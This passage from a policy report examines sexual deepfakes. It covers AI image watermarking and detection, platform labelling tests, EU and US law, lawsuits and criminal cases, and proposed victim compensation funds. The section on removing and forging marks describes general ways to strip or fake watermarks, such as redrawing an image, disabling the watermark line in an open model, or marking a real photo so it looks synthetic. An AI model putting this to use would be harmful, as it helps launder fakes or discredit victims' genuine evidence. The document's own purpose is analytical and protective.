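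A "detected" result can mean that an AI tool generated the image or only edited it. If somebody retouches a genuine nude photo with a tool that adds watermarks, the edited photo carries the watermark even though the body shown is real. People are probably more likely to mistake a fake for a real photo. An employer who checks a fake made with an app that adds no watermark will see "not detected" and may conclude that the picture is real.

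A mark can also help identify the tool that made a picture, and perhaps the account that used it. The public detectors don't show who made a picture, and California's law forbids them to reveal personal data they find in a mark. But the mark's code could include a number that only the developer can match with an account, if it keeps logs. The person depicted would usually need a court order to get the name. Reading a code is also harder than detecting a mark. In Google's tests, 98% of marked pictures were still detectable after the harshest combinations of edits, but the software read only about 89% of the code's bits correctly. That is about 14 errors in 136 bits, so a developer would need to build in a lot of repetition.

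Hosts could use watermarks to find fakes that nobody has reported. A shared watermark would have let forums and messaging groups recognise copies of Grok's pictures that people took from X. A host could send a moderator any picture that contains both nudity and an AI mark. On a pornography site, this should produce fewer mistakes than a nudity classifier alone, because most videos that sex workers post of themselves would have no mark. It would still flag lawful pictures of people who don't exist. Hosts can't use Google's public website for this because its terms ban bulk checks, but OpenAI has let organisations connect their own software to its detector since July 2026.

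Labels do much less about humiliation. When Grok put women in bikinis, everyone reading the thread could see the request and knew the picture was fake. Visitors to the celebrity deepfake sites that prosecutors seized in 2026 had gone there to look at fakes. Experiments on AI labels have mostly tested whether people believe or share news and political material, so they provide little evidence about pictures that viewers enjoy or pass on while knowing they are fake. Labels don't seem to keep audiences away either. On TikTok, labeled AI videos have had a higher median view count than unlabeled ones, although the people who label their videos may be more popular.

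A label identifying a picture as AI-generated may protect a woman's job while leaving her just as exposed. It could even hurt her if a host treats the label as a substitute for removing the picture.

### Removing and forging marks

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID on 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of everyday edit, including cropping, compression, filters and added text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of marked pictures on average, and 99.72% when every edit was as severe as possible. The next best watermark detected 83.37% in the severe test. These are Google's own results for the partner version, not the public website. They suggest that simply forwarding a marked fake will rarely destroy the mark. At the same false-alarm rate, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

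An attacker can also try to remove a watermark deliberately, by adding small distortions that confuse the detector or by having another image model redraw the picture, which may erase the mark. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID resistant to weak redrawing programs, but they acknowledge that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks too expensive for people without access to the system's internals to carry out in large numbers. That may be enough to stop a schoolboy with a phone, but an organised group selling fakes has more reason to pay for an attack.

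Forgery adds a mark to a picture that shouldn't have one. An attacker might want to make a real photo look synthetic, or to blame a fake on an uninvolved company or user. SynthID's pattern depends on the picture it marks, which makes the mark harder to copy onto another picture. Google also explored storing a compact description of each picture it generates, so that a suspicious picture would need both the right code and a match in the database to count as Google's. But anyone can give a real photo a genuine mark by making a small change to it in an editing tool that adds one. An abuser could do this to a photo of the injuries he caused, then point to the detector's result when the victim shows the photo to the police.

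Open-weight models are the biggest gap because the user runs the model and decides whether it adds a mark. Fernandez and colleagues point out that people could turn off the watermark in the open-source image model Stable Diffusion by disabling a single line of code. Their method, Stable Signature, avoids this by building the mark into the part of the model that turns its internal representation into pixels, but a user can still replace that part with an unmarked one from an earlier copy.

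Nudify apps can run on these models, and their operators have little reason to add a mark that would identify their product. So for the woman whose colleague used such an app, a check for a mark will probably return "not detected", while someone targeted with ChatGPT or Google's Gemini has a much better chance of proof. But the mainstream companies also block many sexual requests, so marks are most reliable on the services where sexual fakes are hardest to make.

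### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on several platforms to see what would happen to the credentials. According to its findings, quoted by the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to open.

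Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results, from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, were better but still poor:

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
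|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images, or 14% |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. AI Forensics separately found labels on about half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results and 23% of those on Instagram, though the Instagram sample had only 13 posts.

Some failures have a simple technical cause. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news organisations, explains that Meta's tool marks a picture as synthetic in a standard field of the file. Instagram read that field on some pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. These platforms could fix this without new research.

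The detectors also need work. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose AI tools make images, video or audio, and ran 243 tests for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven companies appeared to have no public detector of their own, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own tool. A woman who doesn't know which tool made a fake of her would have to try each detector, and could still be falsely reassured by all of them.

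### What the law now requires

Most of these companies must now mark their AI output. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires developers to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Indicator reports that all providers offering tools in the EU had to make their output detectable by 2 December. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. The marking duty also covers open-weight systems, but authorities can do little about a copy that someone has altered at home.

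The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply. The 82 signatories of the code's section on marking agreed to provide a detector. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, so companies that haven't signed may still feel pressure to follow it.

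The AI Act's labelling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of his colleague for such purposes therefore doesn't break Article 50 by leaving off the label, though he may break other laws. His colleague has to rely on the mark that the developer's tool was supposed to add.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. It covers providers of generative AI systems that are accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public detector. The Act doesn't require marks on text.

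The next stage of California's AI Transparency Act may matter more to the person depicted, because it covers the platforms that now drop or ignore watermarks and provenance records. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*, from 1 January 2027 large platforms must detect provenance data in what people post and show whether AI generated or altered it. Websites that offer AI models for download will also have duties, which could close part of the gap left by open-weight models, at least for models on well-known sites. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices will have to let genuine photos carry a signed record.

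Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $5,000, and Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that the attorney general or local prosecutors can bring cases. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), private individuals can't sue under the Act. If an app fails to mark a fake, the person depicted can therefore report the app but can't claim compensation for the lost proof.

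The threshold of a million users also leaves out many small apps. SB 1000, a bill before the California legislature in August 2026, would have extended the Act to all generative AI systems, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. It would also have dropped the optional visible label. The wider reach would help people targeted by small nudify apps if someone could enforce the law against operators abroad.

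### Does marking burden honest users?

Masnick argued on Techdirt in August 2026 that marking AI output mostly harms people who use AI properly. A mark shows only whether AI was used, so a writer who had software check a draft may look the same as one who had it write everything. People who oppose any use of AI can then use the mark to accuse others of cheating. He also considers the danger of deepfakes overblown, since viewers have recognised most of them as fake.

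European broadcasters have a similar complaint about visible labels. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines from May required labels on deepfakes even where nobody intended to deceive. *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union and other media groups, warned that such a broad definition would lead to excessive labelling of trusted journalism. Viewers may stop noticing labels if many harmless items carry them.

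These objections are strongest for text, where a mark proves little about how somebody used AI and a false alarm can lead to a student losing a degree. They are weaker for photorealistic pictures of people. Masnick argues that viewers usually spot deepfakes, but a fake nude can harm someone even when nobody is deceived. When a victim does need proof, marking burdens honest users little, because a hidden mark doesn't change how a picture looks and needn't contain anyone's name. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) calls detection "not one challenge but many", and the same rule needn't suit an essay, a news report and a nude. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law, says "the goal isn't to tell people what to believe" and defends marking as a way to inform them.

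Codes that lead back to an account could endanger honest users, such as an activist who makes a satirical picture of a dictator, if the government could read them. The developer can reduce this risk by putting only a random number in the picture and releasing the matching name only when a court orders it. But then a woman depicted in a fake nude couldn't learn who made it from the detector and would have to go to court, which many victims can't afford.

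## What can a victim claim from the person who made the image?

Suppose the woman in the nudify example finds out that her colleague made the picture. In the United States she can report him to the police, and if he is convicted, the court may order him to repay her losses. She can also sue him, and some laws set damages at $150,000 or more. But few people get as far as a judgment, and those who do can collect little from somebody with no money.

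### Prosecution and the first conviction

The criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act took effect on 19 May 2025, a year before its removal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) identifies seven offences, which cover publishing, or threatening to publish, real or fake intimate images of adults or minors. To convict someone of publishing a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly published it without that person's consent, and either meant to harm them or did harm them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Separate, harsher laws cover child sexual abuse material.

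A court that convicts somebody of publishing an image must also order restitution, meaning that the offender repays the victim's losses. The rules, which Congress already used for domestic violence and stalking, cover costs such as therapy, lost income and the legal fees for a protective order, and a judge can't refuse restitution because the offender is poor. But restitution covers only losses that can be added up, so a woman who has missed no work and paid for no treatment would receive little, however badly the picture humiliated her. It also applies only to the publishing offences, so a blackmailer who threatens to post a fake but never does owes nothing under this rule.

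James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He made a pornographic video depicting one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos.

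Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026) recounts the case from an affidavit. One victim went to the police in January 2025 and obtained a protective order. In April she learned that her co-workers had received real and fake sexual images of her. Police seized the phone of the Ohio man, Strahler. He admitted sending the material, and prosecutors charged him in a municipal court. Local police contacted federal investigators only in June, after two more women had called.

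On 8 September 2026 a federal court sentenced Strahler to 15 years. The Take It Down Act probably accounts for little of that sentence, although the U.S. Attorney credited it. The Act's maximum for publishing a fake of an adult is two years, and Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. The Act also can't apply to anything he published before 19 May 2025, which was most of his campaign. It did fill a gap, because Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes (Cole 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

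Neither Cole nor WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) mentions restitution. Federal judges can take up to 90 days after sentencing to set the amount, so the deadline in this case is 7 December 2026. The amount the women will receive is therefore unknown.

State laws vary a good deal. *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence* (Rosen, 2025), a law review note, listed 20 states without a law on sexual deepfakes. New York's criminal law covered altered images but not threats to publish them. Many laws, including the Take It Down Act, punish publishing an image but not making one. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (OpDeathEaters, 2026), an article on an advocacy site, describes Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student who learned that a family friend had made sexual deepfakes of her and about 80 other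 women. She knew of no law he had broken.

As with the removal rules, it is unclear whether a message to one person counts as publishing. Courts sometimes resolve an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, so the colleague may have committed no federal offence if he showed the fake only to a friend in a private chat.

### Suing for a fixed sum

A victim can bring a civil claim without a prosecutor, and has to show only that their account is more likely true than not. Several laws also let victims claim a fixed amount, so they don't have to put a monetary value on the harm.

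| Law | What it covers | What the maker may owe | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2255 of the federal criminal code | Sexual exploitation of a minor, including many sexual images of a real child | $150,000 or actual losses, plus legal fees | In force |
| Federal right to sue, 2022 | Real intimate images; unsettled for fakes | $150,000 or actual losses, plus legal fees | In force |
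| California's deepfake law | Sexually explicit fakes | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if malicious | In force |
| DEFIANCE Act | Sexually explicit fakes | $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases, plus legal fees | Passed by the Senate only |

The 2022 law covers an "intimate visual depiction" and doesn't mention fakes, so people disagree about whether it applies to them. In the Take It Down Act, Congress created separate offences for real images and "digital forgeries", which suggests that it considers them different things. But it also defined a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the older term already includes fakes. The Congressional Research Service describes both readings and notes that the first could undermine the Act's 48-hour removal process, because that section never mentions digital forgeries.

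People shown in sexual fakes as children have a stronger claim, and the leading case predates generative AI. In 2004 Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer and expert witness, downloaded stock photos of two girls and edited them into sexual images. He wanted to show courts that a defendant might not know such a picture involved a real child. The girls were five and six, according to *Poor Judgment Ends in Ohio Attorney Owing $300,000*. Their parents learned of the pictures from federal prosecutors and sued.

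Section 2255 requires a "personal injury". The U.S. District Court noted that both sides accepted that the girls didn't know about the images, and Boland argued that they therefore had no injury. The parents still won $150,000 for each girl, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2012, according to Justia's *Doe v. Boland* (2012). The decision means that a person can be owed damages for a fake image of themselves that they have never heard of. Section 2255 claims also have no time limit, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2255*.

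Boland's editing is close to what a nudify app does now, and prosecutors have treated AI versions the same way. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* describes how Strahler used AI to turn photos of real children he had access to into abuse images. But the choice of charge can complicate a later lawsuit. The U.S. Code's *Civil remedy for personal injuries* lists the offences that allow a claim under Section 2255, and the obscenity offence Strahler admitted isn't among them. The boys whose faces he used would have to show that his videos also broke one of the listed laws.

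### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would settle the argument over the 2022 law by giving people shown in sexual deepfakes an express right to sue. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, while Grok's images were in the news. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* explains that a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made the fake, shared it, asked for it and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded whether there was. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence.

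A victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later. The court could also order the defendant to delete the image.

This would apply to people like Kelley's family friend. Terms.Law's *DEFIANCE Act*, a lawyer's guide, says that a victim suing someone who only made a fake would have to prove that it harmed the person shown or was reasonably likely to. It also says that the fake must be indistinguishable from a real intimate image to a reasonable viewer, so the bill would exclude crude edits and probably most of Grok's bikini pictures.

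As of early December 2026, the House of Representatives had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that the bill had stalled. It lapses if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Some opponents of internet regulation support the bill. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future argues in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that it is specific enough not to threaten online speech. The bill targets the people who make and share the fakes, so unlike the Take It Down Act, it gives platforms no reason to delete lawful posts in a hurry.

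### Rights over a face or a voice

None of these laws helps a man when someone imitates his voice to ask his mother for money. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name and likeness, but it mostly concerns commercial use such as advertising.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, but it appears to have gone no further, and it too lapses in January.

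Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, through an amendment to copyright law. It would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body shared without their consent, and seek compensation. Parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026. Such a right suits voice imitations and non-sexual fakes because victims wouldn't have to prove that a picture was intimate or a statement defamatory, though they would still have to find whoever made the fake.

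### Finding the maker

Kelley, the girls' parents and the co-workers' colleague in Ohio all learned about the images from someone else. A person who finds out late may already have missed the deadline to sue. According to Terms.Law, the deadline for a California claim is usually three years. The DEFIANCE Act partly addresses this problem by allowing more time and counting it from discovery.

Most of the people who use these tools want to target somebody they know, according to an expert whom Rosen quotes, so a victim may well suspect the right person. Proving it is harder. If the account is anonymous, the usual American procedure is as follows:

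1. She sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to seek records early.
2. Her lawyer sends the platform or app a subpoena, a legal demand for records such as the account's email address, payments and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection).
3. If the records contain only an IP address, a second subpoena asks the internet provider whose connection it was.
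4. The provider usually warns the customer, who can object. Courts generally want some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

Attempts to identify the person who made the image can fail at any stage. A company may have deleted its logs, and an app company registered abroad may ignore an American subpoena. An IP address may lead to a family or a student house rather than one person. If the maker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, only the account they posted from can lead to them.

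There is little public evidence on what the whole process costs. Terms.Law advertises $499 for preserving evidence and $399 for a demand letter to a maker the victim has already identified. Neither price includes a lawsuit. Desperate people also pay for help that may be worthless, as the FTC alleged in its case against the company that promised to identify sextortionists. Strahler's case took 20 months from the first complaint to his sentence, even with a known suspect, a search warrant and a confession.

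A victim who sues may also draw attention to the image. American courts normally expect parties to use their real names, though judges can allow a pseudonym. California's law and the 2022 federal law both provide for pseudonyms, and the DEFIANCE Act would add sealed filings and keep the images in the court's custody. In Strahler's case, the court sealed parts of the record because they identified his victims, including his own child. A pseudonym hides a victim's name from the public but not from the man she is suing, who may be an abusive former partner.

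### Collecting the money

Winning against Boland was relatively easy because he had admitted breaking the law, but collecting the money was harder. He filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, which allows what the Sixth Circuit's *In re Boland* calls an "honest but unfortunate debtor" to escape many debts. In January 2020, 16 years after he made the pictures, the court ruled that he still owed the $300,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer who created digital child porn to make a legal point*. Boland was a lawyer with a known name and address, but the ruling still did not guarantee that he could pay.

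Victims may be unable to collect even very large awards. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former boyfriend who had posted real intimate pictures of her. He didn't take part in the trial, and her lawyer acknowledged that she was unlikely to recover the money.

Prison makes payment less likely. Ordinary jobs in federal prisons have paid between 12 and 40 cents an hour. At the top rate, a prisoner working 40 hours a week for 15 years would earn about $12,500. That is a twelfth of one $150,000 award, and Strahler had at least six victims.

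Schoolchildren who make fakes of their classmates rarely have money of their own. Most American states make parents pay for some of the harm their children do deliberately, but usually only up to a limit far below $150,000. Home insurance commonly excludes deliberate acts. A family may also hesitate to bankrupt another family over something a 14-year-old did. If the maker lives abroad, no treaty obliges foreign courts to enforce an American money judgment.

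A public penalty doesn't necessarily compensate the victim. In 2025 an Australian court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting sexual deepfakes of well-known women. That was a civil penalty, so the money goes to the government.

The number of makers is another obstacle. Suing the 669 one-time makers in Fontana and colleagues' Grok sample would take 669 lawsuits, with a separate attempt to identify each person. If the DEFIANCE Act passed, each claim might be worth $150,000 on paper, but lawyers who work for a share of the winnings would still have to consider whether the defendant could pay. The Act would let a winner recover legal fees, but those would also come from the defendant.

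## Could a compensation fund pay victims?

Even a victim who wins in court may collect nothing if the person who made the output is poor, young or abroad. A compensation fund pays eligible victims without requiring them to win a lawsuit. The United States has had one since 2025 for people shown in child sexual abuse material. Congress created it because courts struggled to divide one victim's losses among the thousands of people who possessed her pictures, a problem that also arises when hundreds of people share a fake.

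### From *Paroline* to a fixed payment

Amy, as the courts called her, was a child when a relative abused her and traded photographs of the abuse. Thousands of people obtained copies. As an adult, she estimated her losses at nearly $3.4 million, mostly income she would lose because of the trauma. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images, two of which showed her. An appeals court ruled that he owed the whole sum.

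In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court disagreed. The majority held that an offender owes an amount that fits his own part in the victim's losses, more than a token sum but far less than the total. It gave judges factors to weigh but no formula. If 10,000 people held Amy's pictures and each owed an equal share, she would get $340 from each and would need 10,000 convictions to recover everything. A Justice Department official said the law required victims to request restitution in "scores of cases throughout the country".

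Congress responded with the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*, named after three survivors. Anyone convicted in federal court of distributing, receiving or possessing a victim's pictures now owes her at least $3,000. She can instead take one fixed payment from a government reserve without proving any losses. The payment started at $35,000 and rises with inflation. In 2026 it is $45,969, which 16 offenders would have to pay the minimum to match.

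The Justice Department's *Defined Monetary Assistance Victims Reserve* lists four conditions:

- a federal criminal case has identified the person as a victim of CSAM;
- a federal court has convicted somebody of trafficking in the material that shows them;
- they haven't already received more than the fixed payment in restitution;
- they haven't had a payment from the reserve before.

Claimants don't have to be American or live in the United States. They don't need a lawyer either, and a lawyer who helps can charge at most 15% of the payment.

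The Justice Department's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Defined Monetary Assistance Victims Reserve* (2024) describes the claims process. The claimant sends a form and two identity documents, and a claims manager checks them. The department then looks for a federal case involving a picture of the claimant, using its own records and any case the claimant names. A prosecutor presents the claim to a judge under seal. If the judge finds that the claimant qualifies, the government pays by bank transfer.

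Claimants who take a payment from the fund keep their rights against offenders, but a court deducts the payment if they later seek restitution for the same kind of offence.

### Who finances the reserve, and whom it has paid

Judges charge convicted offenders up to $17,000 for possession, $35,000 for other trafficking and $50,000 for producing the material, and all three limits rise with inflation. The reserve also accepts donations, and the government can add up to $10 million a year from the Crime Victims Fund, which is funded mostly by federal criminal fines. OpenOMB's *Crime Victims Fund and 1 other account*, a federal budget schedule, includes the full $10 million.

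Offenders are an unreliable source of money. Their payments go to restitution before they reach the reserve, and many offenders pay little toward either. *$10 Billion for Crime Victims Missing* (Lucas, 2026) reports a letter in which Republican senators said the Justice Department had failed to collect about $10 billion that convicted criminals owed the Crime Victims Fund. The fund's balance also rises and falls with the size of the fines prosecutors win. It grew from $1.8 billion in 2007 to $12.1 billion in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, and stood at just over $3.6 billion in January 2026, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Overview*.

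The department opened applications in January 2025, more than six years after Congress passed the Act. It doesn't appear to have published how many people it has paid. The Act caps the reserve at $10 million at any one time, enough for 217 payments at the 2026 rate. If the reserve runs out, the department pays claimants in the order judges approved them. Paying the 275 or more direct victims of AI-made material that NCMEC counted in 2024 and 2025 would take $12.6 million, and they would be in the same queue as everyone whose abuse was filmed.

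### Does the reserve cover AI-altered pictures?

Most of the offences that the Act says entitle victims to claim from the reserve use the federal definition of child pornography, which includes a picture altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaging in sexual conduct. So although the Act doesn't mention altered images, a girl whose classmate put her face on a pornographic picture should qualify if a federal court convicts someone of sharing or possessing it. *Doe v. Boland*, the case about the edited stock photos, supports this reading.

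But the Act's list leaves out the separate federal offence of producing or distributing an altered picture of an identifiable child. It also omits the Take It Down Act's offences and the obscenity offence that James Strahler admitted, so the boys whose faces he used couldn't claim based on that conviction. A simple nude may also fall outside the definition, which requires sexual conduct or a lewd display of the body.

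In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated abuse images when "no real child appears in them", according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). The ruling shouldn't affect the girl in the example, because the picture shows her and she is a real child.

The need for a federal conviction will probably exclude more people than any wording in the Act. Most schoolchildren who make fakes of their classmates go through local courts, often juvenile ones, if they are prosecuted at all. The reserve also pays nothing to adults shown in deepfakes.

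### Ordinary schemes for crime victims

Every American state has a scheme that repays some of the costs of crime. To receive federal grants for its scheme, a state must cover medical bills, including counselling, and lost wages that result from a physical injury. A woman whose colleague circulated a fake nude of her has no physical injury, but states may go beyond the federal minimum, so whether she can get help paying for therapy depends on where she lives. Even generous states normally pay her bills but do not compensate her for humiliation.

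A scheme can also become harder to use even when the harm people suffer stays the same. The Alliance for Safety and Justice (2026), an advocacy group, found that California denied nearly one in three applications in the 2024–25 financial year, up from fewer than one in 12 six years earlier. The state's average annual payments fell from $57.6 million to $44.9 million over roughly the same period.

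Britain's Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority (CICA) pays people injured by a "crime of violence", which covers physical attacks, sexual assaults and threats that make somebody fear immediate violence. It can compensate a psychological injury only if the injury comes from one of those crimes, so a claim based only on a fake nude would almost certainly fail. A public inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended in 2022 that the scheme also cover abuse committed online, but in 2025 the government decided not to change the rules.

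Widening the definition would add claims to a system that is already slow. In 2025–26 CICA paid more than £180 million and assessed 43,169 applications, but only a little over 60% of applicants received a first decision within a year.

### Design choices in other funds

Funds for other kinds of harm have had to settle many of the same questions. Three are especially relevant because an industry finances them.

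| Fund | Who pays in | What the claimant must show | The right to sue | How the fund checks claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injuries, US | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose | An injury that the vaccine caused or that the law presumes it caused | The claimant must try the fund first, and can sue only after turning down its decision | Medical records, reviewed by government doctors and a special court |
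| Uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, UK | Motor insurers, and so everyone with a policy | That the other driver was at fault and caused the loss | The fund can recover what it paid from the driver | Accident details, police reports and medical evidence |
| Oil spills, US | Mainly the oil industry, through a tax on each barrel | A loss that the spill caused | The claimant normally asks the polluter first, and the fund takes over any claim it pays | Invoices, accounts and other records |

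The British drivers' fund is the closest match for deepfakes. It compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers they can't identify, and careful drivers pay into it because those people would otherwise get nothing. Claimants still have to show that there was an accident. A deepfake victim would similarly have to show that somebody else made or shared the picture, but wouldn't have to identify that person.

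None of this guarantees quick payment. Five years after the Boy Scouts of America agreed to a settlement for survivors of sexual abuse, the survivors were still waiting for compensation, while lawyers had collected $40 million in fees (LaGrone, 2026, *Attorneys collect millions while Boy Scout sex abuse survivors wait for payments*). Assessing each person's suffering takes time and expertise, so a fund for tens of thousands of small claims would need a fixed payment or a short scale of payments. The 15% limit on lawyers' fees in the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act would also be worth copying.

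A fund must also decide what to do when claims exceed its money. The abuse-image reserve pays victims in turn. The US fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, which relies largely on money from federal enforcement cases, instead pays everyone a fraction of what they are owed. The Justice Department reported that the fund had authorised just over $7 billion for more than 20,000 people and still owed them over $120 billion. A later payout took the total authorised above $10 billion. A levy on companies can be raised when claims increase, but income from fines and settlements can't be relied on to increase with them.

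### Proposals for AI

In *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), policy researchers Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman make the proposal closest to a compensation fund. They compare harms from AI, including bullying with deepfakes, to a public health crisis or an environmental disaster. Fines paid by technology companies usually go into a general treasury, but Laroia and Slaiman want state attorneys general and judges to direct the money to consumer education, digital literacy, independent research and enforcement.

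Individual victims aren't on that list. Better enforcement might help protect other women from colleagues who use nudify apps, but it wouldn't pay for therapy for women already harmed. Attorneys general could set aside part of a settlement for payments to victims, though the amount would depend on which companies they had sued. People harmed by a tool whose maker never settled would get nothing unless the fund also covered them.

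In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a compensation fund for damage caused by robots and limiting the liability of manufacturers who paid into it. The Parliament had physical accidents in mind, and the Commission never proposed such a fund.

A levy on developers would give a deepfake fund a steadier income. No government appears to have introduced one for this purpose. Many European countries charge a similar levy on phones, printers and other copying equipment to compensate authors and musicians. Every buyer pays a little, including those who never copy anything.

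### What would a levy cost?

Suppose a fund makes 100,000 awards of $5,000 a year, and developers' services generate 10 billion images a year. All three numbers are assumptions. The levy is the total cost of the awards divided by the number of images:

100,000 × $5,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = $0.05

Each image would cost 5 cents more, and one image in 100,000 would lead to an award. Both the number of awards and their size change the result a great deal:

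| Awards a year | $1,000 each | $5,000 each | $45,969 each (the reserve's 2026 payment) | $150,000 each (the federal civil claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents | 4.6 cents | 15 cents |
| 100,000 | 1 cent | 5 cents | 46 cents | $1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 cents | 50 cents | $4.60 | $15 |

The number of awards is the hardest figure to predict. Based on UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million children a year, 100,000 awards would cover one in 12 of those children and no adults. If half of the children claimed, $5,000 awards would need a levy of 30 cents. The actual share could be much lower, and would depend partly on publicity. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes a rise in new claims, from an average of 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025, to the fund's outreach, more than two decades after the attacks.

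The number of images is easier to estimate, and 10 billion is probably too low. Google alone watermarked 100 billion images and videos in less than three years. With 50 billion images a year, the 5-cent levy falls to 1 cent. Google charged software developers about 4 cents for an image from one of its models in 2025, so a 5-cent levy would have more than doubled that price, and a 1-cent levy would have raised it by a quarter.

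Checking claims costs money too. If each check costs $500 and the fund rejects a third of claims, roughly California's rate, it must check 150,000 claims to make 100,000 awards. That adds $75 million, or three quarters of a cent per image. This is tolerable for $5,000 awards, where it adds 15% to the cost, but it adds 75% to the cost of $1,000 awards. The fund would also need a large staff, since 150,000 claims is more than three times what CICA assessed in a year.

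So a lower award isn't necessarily a better design. The $5,000 in the example would pay for several months of therapy in much of the United States, and it is a ninth of what the abuse-image reserve pays. Most victims might not claim a $1,000 award, because they would have to show a stranger the picture to get it.

### Fake claims

A fund for deepfake victims would have a fraud problem that the other funds mostly don't. Anyone can make a sexual deepfake of themselves in a few seconds and claim $5,000, or two friends can make them of each other. The abuse-image reserve avoids this by relying on a conviction, but that rule would exclude nearly everyone an AI fund is meant to help. Requiring a police report would exclude fewer people, but many victims have good reasons to avoid the police.

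The fund could instead accept other evidence, such as a platform's record that it removed the picture after a valid request, a school's disciplinary finding, or messages in which the maker shared the picture. It could store a hash of each picture to avoid paying for the same one twice. Limiting each person to one payment, as in the reserve, would remove any profit in producing more pictures. Some dishonest claims would still succeed. If one award in ten were fraudulent, the fund in the example would lose $50 million, or half a cent per image, which seems acceptable if it avoids treating every claimant as a suspect.

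### Would a fund let the people responsible off the hook?

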